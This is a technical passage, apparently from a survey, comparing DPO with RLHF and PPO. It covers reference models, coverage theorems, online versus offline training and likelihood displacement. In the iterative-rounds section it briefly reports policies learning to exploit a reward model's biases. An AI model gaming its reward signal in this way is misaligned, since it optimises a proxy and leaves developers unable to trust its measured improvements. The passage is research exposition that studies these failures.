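That is RLHF's optimal margin, whether positive or negative. The two methods therefore have the same optimum if the labels follow Bradley-Terry, the comparisons cover all the answers and the policy is flexible enough. A poor reference model then misleads both. The same formula for DPO's optimum appears in the paper's appendices, along with an acknowledgment that RLHF would also favor the rejected answer.

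The proof reaches a different conclusion because its two halves assume different labels. Where the optimal margin is positive, the proof uses Bradley-Terry labels, some of which favor the worse answer. Where the optimal margin is negative, every label favors the same answer, so a higher margin always reduces the loss. With such one-sided labels, a higher margin would also reduce the loss under a good reference model, so the difference comes from the labels rather than the reference model.

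Real data are often one-sided because many datasets contain only one label per pair. With a reference margin of −30 and β = 0.1, DPO's loss on such a pair is about 0.127 at a policy margin of −10 and 0.018 at +10. A flexible policy can keep lowering its loss by moving past the intended optimum, which in this case would correct the reference model's ranking. RLHF can exaggerate the reward gap in the same way, because its reward model trains on the same labels with the same form of loss. With finite data, the methods differ in how well the reward model and the policy generalize from one pair to another.

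Weak gradients matter because training runs are short, often between one and three passes through the data. In this example, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.119 at a margin of −10 and 0.047 at zero, where the ranking would change. A run can easily end before the margin reaches zero. Yang and colleagues tracked the pairs on which the policy had improved on the reference model but still favored the rejected answer, and found that many stayed that way under DPO.

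Their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), requires an extra margin on each pair, and most pairs moved to the correct ranking under it. To test DPO and CPO with bad reference models, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained each corrupted model on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval, DPO scored 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, respectively, and CPO scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%.

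This is good evidence that CPO handles a bad starting model better than DPO does. It doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model, because training also started from the corrupted model. CPO also did worse with corruption than without it, when it scored 34.0%. The team didn't train an RLHF model from the corrupted versions, so the experiment can't show that RLHF would have done better.

With an ordinary reference model, the gains were much smaller. On AlpacaEval, with an earlier version of GPT-4 as the judge, CPO scored 26.6% and DPO 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. If DPO treated nearly half the pairs badly wrong, one might expect a correction to help more. The team also tried clipping negative reference margins to zero, as HyPO does. This scored 23.9% with a different judge, ten points below CPO's score from that judge. They reported no score from that judge for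 DPO with an ordinary reference model, so the test does not show whether clipping improved on DPO.

Yang and colleagues add that RLHF's failures are easier to diagnose, since a developer can adjust β or improve the reward model, while DPO's loss curve doesn't show that anything is wrong. They are right about the loss alone, but DPO already computes the policy's probability for both answers in every pair, so a developer can track how many pairs the policy still ranks in the wrong order with almost no extra computation.

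### Moving the reference model

Developers can also update the reference model during training or remove it. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), removing it saves memory and computation, while updating it is meant to give the policy more freedom without losing stability.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduced Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), the best-known method for updating the reference model during DPO training. TR-DPO can either blend the policy's parameters into the reference model's after every training step (a *soft update*) or replace the reference model with a copy of the policy at fixed intervals (a *hard update*).

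Each hard update, which makes the current policy the new reference model, weakens the pull towards the original model. With a reward gap of 2 and β = 0.1, the optimal margin is 2/0.1 = 20 above the reference margin. If the original reference margin is −30 and each round runs to its optimum, the margin rises to −10, then +10, then +30. Two such rounds give the same policy as one round at half the β, and ten give the same policy as one at a tenth.

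In practice, however, moving the reference had a different effect from lowering β. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue with several values of β, and GPT-4 rated the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. DPO and TR-DPO did about equally well when the trained models stayed close to the original, but TR-DPO's answers were better at the same KL divergence when the models moved farther away.

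The two approaches have the same optimum in theory, so the benefit probably comes from the path training takes. A hard update returns every pair's gradient weight to 0.5, including pairs the model had nearly stopped learning from. This fits the team's explanation that DPO's loss becomes too flat for training to correct an early mistake.

The gains were uneven. On dialogue and summarization, with Pythia models of three sizes, hard updates beat ordinary DPO in five of six comparisons, and soft updates beat it in three. On a supervised version of Llama 3 8B, hard updates raised the AlpacaEval score from 18.2% to 27.7%, but on the official instruction-tuned version they raised it only from 40.3% to 42.8%. The team took the DPO scores for Llama from an earlier paper instead of rerunning DPO.

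A moving reference also needs more tuning and computation. The team updated the reference every 512 steps for the Pythia models but every 32 steps for Llama. Because the reference model changes during training, a developer can't compute its probabilities just once beforehand.

### Training without a reference model

Without the reference model, its margin drops out of the formula and the optimal margin is $\Delta/\beta$. The policy no longer inherits the reference model's wrong rankings, but it also loses the information about which answers are fluent and sensible. Liu and colleagues prove that DPO without a reference model corresponds to maximizing reward plus β times the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. This is, in effect, the same as using a reference model that gives every string the same probability.

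They tested this loss on Mistral-7B. At the best setting, the model trained with it won 12.8% of comparisons, compared with 16.3% for DPO with a well-chosen β, and its answers were about twice as long. But it ranked 69.7% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 60.5% for DPO. A third version, whose reference model was given the answers without the prompts, won 13.6% of comparisons.

Successful reference-free methods add some other restraint. ORPO adds a supervised loss that raises the probability of the preferred answers. SimPO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, so long answers are not automatically at a disadvantage.

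Yuan and colleagues tested four models with a fixed reference model, a moving one and no reference model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The "supervised" models had only supervised fine-tuning before the preference stage, while the "instruct" models are the developers' own instruction-tuned versions.

| Method | Reference model | Mistral 7B, supervised | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, supervised | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
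|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed | 22.6% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| TR-DPO | Moving | 24.9% | 36.5% | 31.8% | 46.7% |
| SimPO | None | 27.3% | 38.4% | 30.7% | 46.0% |
| HyPO, full version | Fixed, clipped | 32.8% | 38.9% | 34.7% | 49.5% |

A fixed reference did worst on all four models. SimPO beat TR-DPO on both Mistral models, but TR-DPO narrowly beat SimPO on both Llama models, so neither is clearly better. HyPO scored highest, but its reference model had already been trained with SimPO, which gave HyPO an advantage over the other methods.

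In other studies, dropping the reference model appears to help less. Yang and colleagues reported 25.9% for SimPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, less than a point above DPO, and only 17.3% for ORPO. Zephyr, an earlier model trained using DPO with β at 0.1, scored below ORPO. When Liu and colleagues lowered β to 0.01 in a comparable setting, DPO scored 16.3% and ORPO 14.7%. A poorly chosen β can therefore make using a reference model look like a disadvantage.

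Scores from different papers are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. Gorbatovski and colleagues report a score of 24.9% for Meta's official Llama 3 8B Instruct before any further training, while Yang and colleagues report 13.5%. That difference is larger than any gap between SimPO and DPO in these studies.

### What is known about PPO

RLHF's optimum follows the same formula, so β and the reference model should matter for PPO too, but there is much less evidence about the size of their effect.

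*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tests a version of PPO that keeps the usual KL penalty for distance from the reference, which is the initial model, and adds a second penalty for distance from the policy's most recent version. On a helpfulness task, standard PPO beat the initial model in 80.9% of comparisons, compared with 88.4% for PPO with both penalties and 90.4% for PPO with both penalties and clipping. PPO's results therefore depend on the design of its penalties, but this experiment doesn't show what happens when the reference model is better or worse.

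Xu and colleagues found that replacing PPO's fixed reference model with a moving average improved its results on programming problems but made almost no difference on dialogue. TR-DPO had a stronger effect on some chat models, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

PPO has a practical advantage in setting β because it samples answers from the current policy during training. A developer can measure the KL divergence throughout the run and adjust β to hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In offline DPO, the developer chooses β in advance and has to generate answers separately to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

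A poor starting model can also hurt PPO in a way that the formula does not capture. PPO can reinforce a good answer only after the policy has written one. If the starting model writes a good answer to some kind of prompt once in a million attempts, PPO would need on average about 2,000 batches of 512 such attempts to sample one. DPO can raise the probability of a good answer in its training data however unlikely the starting model was to write it.

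None of these studies repeated Liu and colleagues' β sweep using PPO, or trained PPO with a deliberately corrupted reference model. DPO's sensitivity to β and the reference model is well documented, but nobody has yet shown that PPO is less sensitive.

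## What happens when the preference data are narrow

The reference model matters most for answers that the preference data don't contain. These are nearly all the possible answers, because a dataset often has only two for each prompt and the trained policy can write anything. *Coverage* is how well the data include the answers the trained policy might give. Poor coverage is the main reason RLHF's advocates give for calling DPO less robust.

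### Three answers and one comparison

The three-answer example from Xu and colleagues relied on a reference model that never gave the third answer. Suppose instead that it gives the three answers probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The data still contain a single pair, in which the labeler preferred the first answer to the second. Any policy that never gives the second answer brings DPO's loss down to zero, including these two:

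| Policy | DPO's loss | KL divergence from the reference | RLHF's penalty at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0, 0.02 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.068 |
| 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0 | 3.27 | 0.327 |

RLHF's penalty differs between the two policies because it applies to answers that the policy samples. The lower policy produces the third answer nine times in ten, and each time the penalty is 0.1 × log(0.9/0.02), or about 0.38. Training makes that answer rarer unless the reward model scores it highly enough to offset the penalty. DPO computes probabilities only for the two recorded answers, so its loss does not change when the third becomes common.

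As before, the penalty fails if the reward model overrates the third answer enough. If the reward model scores the first and third answers equally and the second far below them, RLHF's optimal policy gives the three answers probabilities of about 0.96, 0 and 0.04. If it scores the third answer 0.54 above the first, the optimal policy is the bad policy in the table.

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can produce also minimizes DPO's loss, but that RLHF cannot produce every policy that minimizes DPO's loss. Their proof of the second claim relies on an answer that the reference model never gives. If the reference model gives every answer some probability and the reward model can assign any scores, RLHF can produce all of these policies.

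Whether DPO reaches the bad policy depends on the network. If each answer had its own adjustable score, a training step would raise the first answer's score, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged, so the third answer would become less likely. The danger comes from parameters shared between answers, because a change meant to raise the first answer's score can also raise the third's.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in a model that had to reply in a fixed format. With offline DPO and a small β, the model became unreliable at keeping to the format on unfamiliar prompts. With GRPO, it kept to the format, since it trained on its own answers and received a reward of −1 for each malformed one. But that reward checked the format directly, so GRPO training also used information that DPO's pairs may not have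 supplied.

### What the coverage theorems prove

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned the argument about coverage into theorems. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the answers in the data come from the reference model. Coverage then depends on the largest value of

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

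*Global coverage* means that this ratio stays below some constant $C_{\text{global}}$ for every policy, which requires the reference model to give every answer a reasonable probability. *Partial coverage* requires the ratio to stay below a constant, $C_{\text{local}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Without global coverage, DPO can provably fail completely, even if its implicit reward is almost exactly right on the data. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third, both answers have a true reward of 0, and β is 0.1. If the implicit reward is −0.01 for both answers, it is off by only 0.01, and the policy must give each of them a probability of 0.5 × $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.45. The remaining probability, about 10%, goes to the third answer. This makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite,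 so the policy scores minus infinity on the objective that RLHF and DPO share.

For RLHF, Song and colleagues add the assumption that the learned reward always lies between −B and B. RLHF's policy scores at least as well on the learned objective as the reference model does, and moving away from the reference can gain at most 2B in reward. The KL divergence therefore cannot exceed 2B/β, and partial coverage within that distance is enough. If ε is the average squared error of the reward on the data, the shortfalls from the best possible score are

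$$\text{DPO: order } C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{RLHF: order } C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

The local constant is never larger than the global one, so RLHF's guarantee is at least as good.

Much of the difference comes from the limit on the reward. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same counterexample without this limit. They defend assuming it by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, while nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit reward.

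RLHF's guarantee can also be very loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the KL limit is 20. The optimal policy could make an answer up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as the reference model does. The theorems show that DPO lacks a safeguard RLHF has, but not how often that safeguard makes a difference in practice.

The team's remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), tests that safeguard on its own. (Yuan and colleagues' Hybrid-DPO, also called HyPO, is a different method.) It keeps DPO's loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty on new answers sampled from the policy. These answers need no labels, so the method needs no reward model.

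On Reddit summaries, the hybrid method raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5%, and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. The win rate of a model half the size rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. These figures are averages over three runs. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid method left it at 8.09. A penalty on sampled answers is therefore useful even without a reward model. The hybrid method still fell short of published PPO results on the summaries, so the penalty probably accounts for only part of RLHF's lead.

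### Changing the data in a safety experiment

Xu and colleagues tested how the data affect DPO on a real task by varying its training data from SafeRLHF, the dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful answer in a pair as preferred when both were safe, and the safer answer as preferred otherwise. They started from a Llama 2 model trained with supervised learning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset whose answers differ from those in SafeRLHF.

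| Training | Helpfulness | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO, after tuning on safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |
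| PPO, after tuning on safe answers | +4.47 | 99.6% |

Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a closer match between the model and the preference data, but imitating safe answers also teaches safety directly, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the match. PPO reached a 99.5% safety rate from the mismatched starting model. The extra fine-tuning added only 0.1 points to that rate but made the resulting model more helpful.

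Removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe improved both the safety and helpfulness scores. In those pairs, DPO had been raising the probability of an unsafe answer relative to a worse one. Also removing the pairs in which both answers were safe made the model safer still but lowered its helpfulness score by more than five points.

Iterative DPO started from the tuned model and used the latest policy as the reference in each round. Its safety rate reached 99.7% after two rounds, but its helpfulness barely changed over four rounds and stayed far below PPO's. Xu and colleagues don't explain why fresh answers solved the safety problem but didn't close the gap in helpfulness.

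### The same loss, online and offline

Comparisons between PPO and DPO change both the loss function and the source of the answers. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) changes only the source. It uses IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two answers' log-probability ratios towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely.

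An 11-billion-parameter model simulated human preferences by relabeling the response pairs in four datasets: Reddit summaries, Chatbot Arena conversations, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For the online policy, the team trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label the policy's new answers. Online training therefore had no extra information about the simulated preferences. Both policies had 770 million parameters.

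Online training won more comparisons than offline training at the same KL divergence and reached higher peak performance on all four datasets. Its lead was larger on summaries and helpfulness. Better tuning does not explain the result, because the offline runs covered several settings while the online runs used one fixed setting.

They then tested five possible explanations.

In one experiment on coverage, an offline policy was trained on every pair saved from an online run. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, and shuffling them slightly did no harm. When the order was fully random, the policy performed little better than with the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result.

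The team built a dataset from the finished online policy's answers, which were much better than the original ones. Offline training on this dataset produced a model barely better than the supervised one.

The separate preference model ranked pairs of answers more accurately than the offline policies did. But offline policies with higher ranking accuracy did not write better answers, and the online policies wrote the best answers even though they ranked the original pairs no better than chance.

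When the team replaced IPO's contrastive loss with plain imitation of the preferred answer, online training kept its lead on every dataset tested except Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, the shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so coverage may explain more of the gap when the loss doesn't lower the probability of the rejected answer.

The gap remained with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. As model size increased, the gap narrowed slowly for ordinary offline data and faster for the shuffled online data on two of three tasks.

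The remaining factor was when the data were generated. Offline training worked best when at least one answer in each preference pair came from the starting model, as in the first steps of an online run. Good answers from a much later policy helped little because the starting model would almost never write them.

The shuffling result limits how much the coverage theorems can explain, because the shuffled data contained every answer the online policy had learned from. One likely reason for the remaining gap is that the recorded pairs corrected the online policy's mistakes. An offline policy makes different mistakes as it trains, and those pairs may not include them. Coverage mattered more in the larger models, so these results from small models with simulated preferences may understate its importance.

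### How much online DPO recovers

DPO's defenders can argue that these experiments show a problem with fixed data, not with DPO. Tang and colleagues used a direct loss for both offline and online training, and online training still did better. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO roughly matched GRPO, and that the training answers didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. On the mathematics test, updating the model that generated the answers only every 100 steps gave a score of 58.9%, about the same as updating it at every step.

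Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why fresh answers help. Each round moves the policy closer to the target, so its next answers cover the target better and their labels carry more information. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting model covers the target, $D$ limit how far the target's parameters are from the starting model's, and $\epsilon$ be the acceptable error. Leaving out constants and the number of features, the required numbers of pairs are

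$$\text{offline: } \frac{C}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{online: the larger of } \frac{D^2}{\epsilon^2} \text{ and } C\log\frac{D}{\epsilon}.$$

With $C=10{,}000$, $D=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, offline training needs about a million preference pairs and online DPO needs about 39,000. Both need a first batch of order $C$ pairs, because a model that never samples a good answer can't learn to prefer it.

The theorem assumes that the policy is of a simple kind that can represent the target, and that the labels follow people's true preferences in every round. A policy too limited to represent those preferences may gain nothing from fresh answers, as in Shi and colleagues' example. If a reward model supplies the labels, online DPO converges to the reward model's preferences, including its errors.

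Kim and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the judge. Llama's AlpacaEval score rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4% over three online rounds, while three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%. Offline DPO did slightly better on a few other benchmarks, including one for truthfulness. In a smaller summarization test, averaged over five runs, online DPO kept improving for five rounds, while offline DPO got worse after its first pass through the data.

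This recovery gives up some of DPO's simplicity, since generating and scoring new answers takes a lot of computation. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut the total computation to about a third, without losing quality, by selecting the prompts on which the current policy still has the most to learn before generating any answers.

### When repeated rounds go wrong

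Repeated rounds also create a feedback loop, since each policy writes the data for the next. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyze this loop for IPO and find similar behavior in DPO. In one round, IPO multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\text{average chance of beating a sampled answer}}{\beta}\Big)$$

and rescales the results. What the policy learns therefore depends on which answers the sample contains. Suppose people prefer the first of three answers to each of the others 51% of the time, and the second to the third 99% of the time. If the sample consists almost entirely of the third answer, the second scores about 0.99 and the first only 0.51, so the policy favors the second. Chen and colleagues prove that such reversals cannot happen when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which these don't.

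Over several rounds of training, the policy can cycle among responses. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a policy that mostly writes A produces comparisons that favor C. Once it mostly writes C, the comparisons favor B, and then A again. Group preferences can form such a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Chen and colleagues prove that the oscillation can persist when the updates are large and most of the data come from the current policy.

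Consistent preferences carry the opposite risk, a collapse in variety. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two answers, β is 0.1, and each training round uses the latest policy as its reference. Every round then multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $e^2$. Its probability rises from 50% to 88%, then 98%, then 99.8%, even though 30% of people prefer the other answer. The paper also identifies milder settings that guarantee convergence.

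Kim and colleagues raise the same objection to resetting the reference in each round and test it on REBEL, an online method that fits the policy's log-probability ratios to differences in reward. When the reference was reset every round, the AlpacaEval score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version corrected for the compounding kept rising, to 44.1%. These differences are small but in the predicted direction.

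Starting each round of training from the previous round's model can also amplify quirks. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) used DPO to give a 4-billion-parameter model a particular trait, then ran repeated rounds of DPO on it. Two of the traits tested grew stronger in later rounds, sometimes to an extreme. This mostly did not happen when each round restarted from the original model.

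A fixed reference model is not always safer, though. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, online DPO's answers became much shorter when the reference stayed fixed, and the reward fell too. Answers also became less varied in all their online mathematics runs, with both DPO and GRPO, and directly rewarding variety did not reliably prevent this. Variety fell less on general instructions, where a reward model gave graded scores. For the sudden divergences they saw in DPO, they recommend raising a small constant in the optimizer that keeps updates from staying large when the gradient is close to zero.

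Label errors can also build up between rounds. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of iterative DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model. With clean labels, the model's win rate over the supervised model rose from 58.2% in the first round to 62.0% in the second and 63.9% in the third. With a tenth of the labels flipped, it peaked at 61.5% in the second round and fell to 59.7% in the third. Using a weighted average of all the earlier policies as the reference, instead of only the latest, raised the third-round win rate to 68.4%.

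Online DPO can do worse than offline DPO. *CroCo* (2026) compared the two in multilingual training, using the same reward model for both. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points over the baseline by step 200 and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline and varied much more. *CroCo* attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline DPO used that model only once, to label a fixed set of answers. PPO also optimizes against a reward model throughout training, so it can fail in the same way.

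## Why DPO can make preferred answers less likely

DPO's loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability has changed compared with the rejected answer's, with both changes measured from the reference model. Training can therefore lower the loss while making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

Suppose β is 0.1, and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. Before training, the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Training then lowers the two log-probabilities to −55 and −90, which are changes of −15 and −48. The loss becomes

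$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-0.1\,(-15+48)}\big)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-3.3}\big)\approx 0.036.$$

The loss is now almost zero, but the preferred answer has become $e^{15}$ (about 3.3 million) times less likely. A policy that raised the preferred answer's log-probability to −25 and lowered the rejected answer's to −60 would have the same loss.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. The policy would almost never have written this answer word for word, since its probability started at only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but the fall matters because other answers use the same tokens in similar places. If the answer has 50 tokens, a drop of 15 in its log-probability makes each token about 26% less likely on average, and the lost probability goes to other tokens.

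### Why similar pairs fall together

A small training step moves the model's parameters in the direction $g_w-g_l$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. The resulting changes are proportional to

$$\text{preferred: } \|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

The margin between the answers grows by $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2=4$, $\|g_l\|^2=9$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=5$, the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 1 and that of the rejected answer falls by 4.

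Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, in *Smaug* (2024), attributed the drop to pairs that differ by only a few tokens. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem might be identical except for one number, which is right in the preferred solution and wrong in the other. The tokens before that number have no effect on training, because their gradients cancel. The tokens after it are the same in both solutions, but their contexts differ slightly. If the next word has a probability of 0.9 after the right number and 0.6 after the wrong one, DPO raises the word's score in the first context in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and lowers it in the second in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the model represents the two contexts almost identically, the decrease outweighs the increase, and the word becomes less likely even after the right number.

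Razin and colleagues tested whether the number of differing tokens predicts displacement. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by several measures of similarity, took subsets of 512 pairs from different points in each ranking, and trained models on each subset with DPO. The number of differing tokens did not predict which subsets made the preferred answers less likely. Their own measure, the CHES score, ranked the subsets by displacement perfectly on every model tested, and training on the subsets with low scores made the preferred answers more likely. The score has the same form as the condition above, but replaces the gradients with the sum of the model's internal representations of each answer.

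Similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers matters, rather than similarity in their wording. Length matters too, since pairs with a high CHES score often have a longer rejected answer.

### Where the lost probability goes

The same team trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers, to see which tokens gained probability. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

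| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to variants of the preferred token, such as "yes" in lower case. When the tokens meant nearly the same thing, the probability often went to the opposite answer.

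Razin and colleagues trace the drop in the preferred answer's likelihood to the vectors that represent tokens. A model scores each token by multiplying its vector by the model's internal state, and a DPO step moves that state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. As a simplified example, suppose the preferred token is "No", the rejected token is "Never", and each vector is a single number for disagreement: 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1, and adding −1 to the state lowers the score of "No" by 2 and of "Never" by 3, but raises the score of "Yes" by 2. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", which reduces the DPO loss, but falls relative to "Yes".

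Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another cause, the *squeezing effect*. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and training lowers the log-probability of the last one. The gradient raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 95.7%, 2.8%, 1.3% and 0.2%. The leading token gains almost six percentage points, less than one of them from the rejected token and the rest from the two tokens that training did not target.

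The effect depends on the rejected token being unlikely. If the rejected token starts at 60% and the two alternatives start at 30% and 10%, the same step changes the probabilities to about 44%, 44% and 12%, so both alternatives become more likely.

An equal upward push on a preferred token in the same position would cancel the squeezing, but in DPO this happens only until the two answers diverge. After that, the downward push acts on contexts from the rejected answer, and its effects can spread to other similar contexts.

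Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, tracking the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer to 500 training prompts. Under offline DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both fell. To find out what had become more likely, the researchers took the model's most probable token at each point in the preferred answer. The log-probability of that sequence rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Such a sequence need not be a good or even coherent answer, and the researchers suggest that this concentration of probability on the model's top tokens explains why DPO models sometimes repeat phrases.

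### When a fall is expected

DPO's inventors replied that some decline is normal. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\;\le 0.$$

Answers drawn from the reference model have a lower log-probability, on average, under any policy that differs from it. This is true even when the new policy is better. If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and training changes them to 0.65 and 0.35 because the first is better, the log-ratio of new to old probability averages about −0.43 over the reference model's answers. The average is negative because the answer that the reference model usually gives has become less likely.

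Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before running DPO. Those answers then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-probability should fall as well. In the summarization runs in *From r to Q\**, it fell when the model had been fine-tuned this way and showed no clear trend otherwise. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning. *From r to Q\** also warns that lowering the probability of all the recorded data in favor of new answers could cause overfitting.

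In a later paper from an overlapping team, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. They compared each model's win rate with the drop in the log-probability it assigned to preferred answers. As the drop grew, the win rate first rose and then declined. They conclude that falling probabilities are necessary for improvement, but the curves show only that the two occur together until the win rate peaks.

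A fall in the preferred answer's probability is harmless if the answers that become more likely are just as good. In open-ended conversation, many answers are as good as the preferred one, which may be why DPO often improves chat models despite displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several reports that DPO lowers scores in mathematics and reasoning, and points out that only a few answers to such problems are correct. Displacement may also have contributed to DPO's score of zero on CodeContests.

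### Safety training that reduced refusals

*Unintentional Unalignment* provides the clearest case of harm. Razin and colleagues wanted to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties.

After DPO on these pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the unsafe training prompts, down from 74.4%. Gemma 2B's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models' rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The training aimed only to make the models safer, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

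In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". Making one refusal less likely also made the other less likely, and compliant answers became more likely. Training only on these pairs reduced refusals, and so did training only on pairs of two compliant answers.

### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy adds a supervised term that rewards a high probability for the preferred answer:

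$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop. However, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) shows that a model can lose other abilities even when the probability of the preferred answers holds steady. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on preference pairs about financial filings, using the extra term and a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities per token. The preferred answers stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the growth in the reward margin came from making the rejected answers less likely.

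Averaged over eight runs, accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed (−0.55 points), and accuracy at writing tool calls fell by 3.5 points. But on a task that required a single category label, accuracy fell by 30 points. Most of the preference pairs favored long analytical answers, and the label task resembled these least. Yuan did not test training without the supervised term, so it is unclear whether the term reduced the drop in accuracy or added to it by training the model on long answers.

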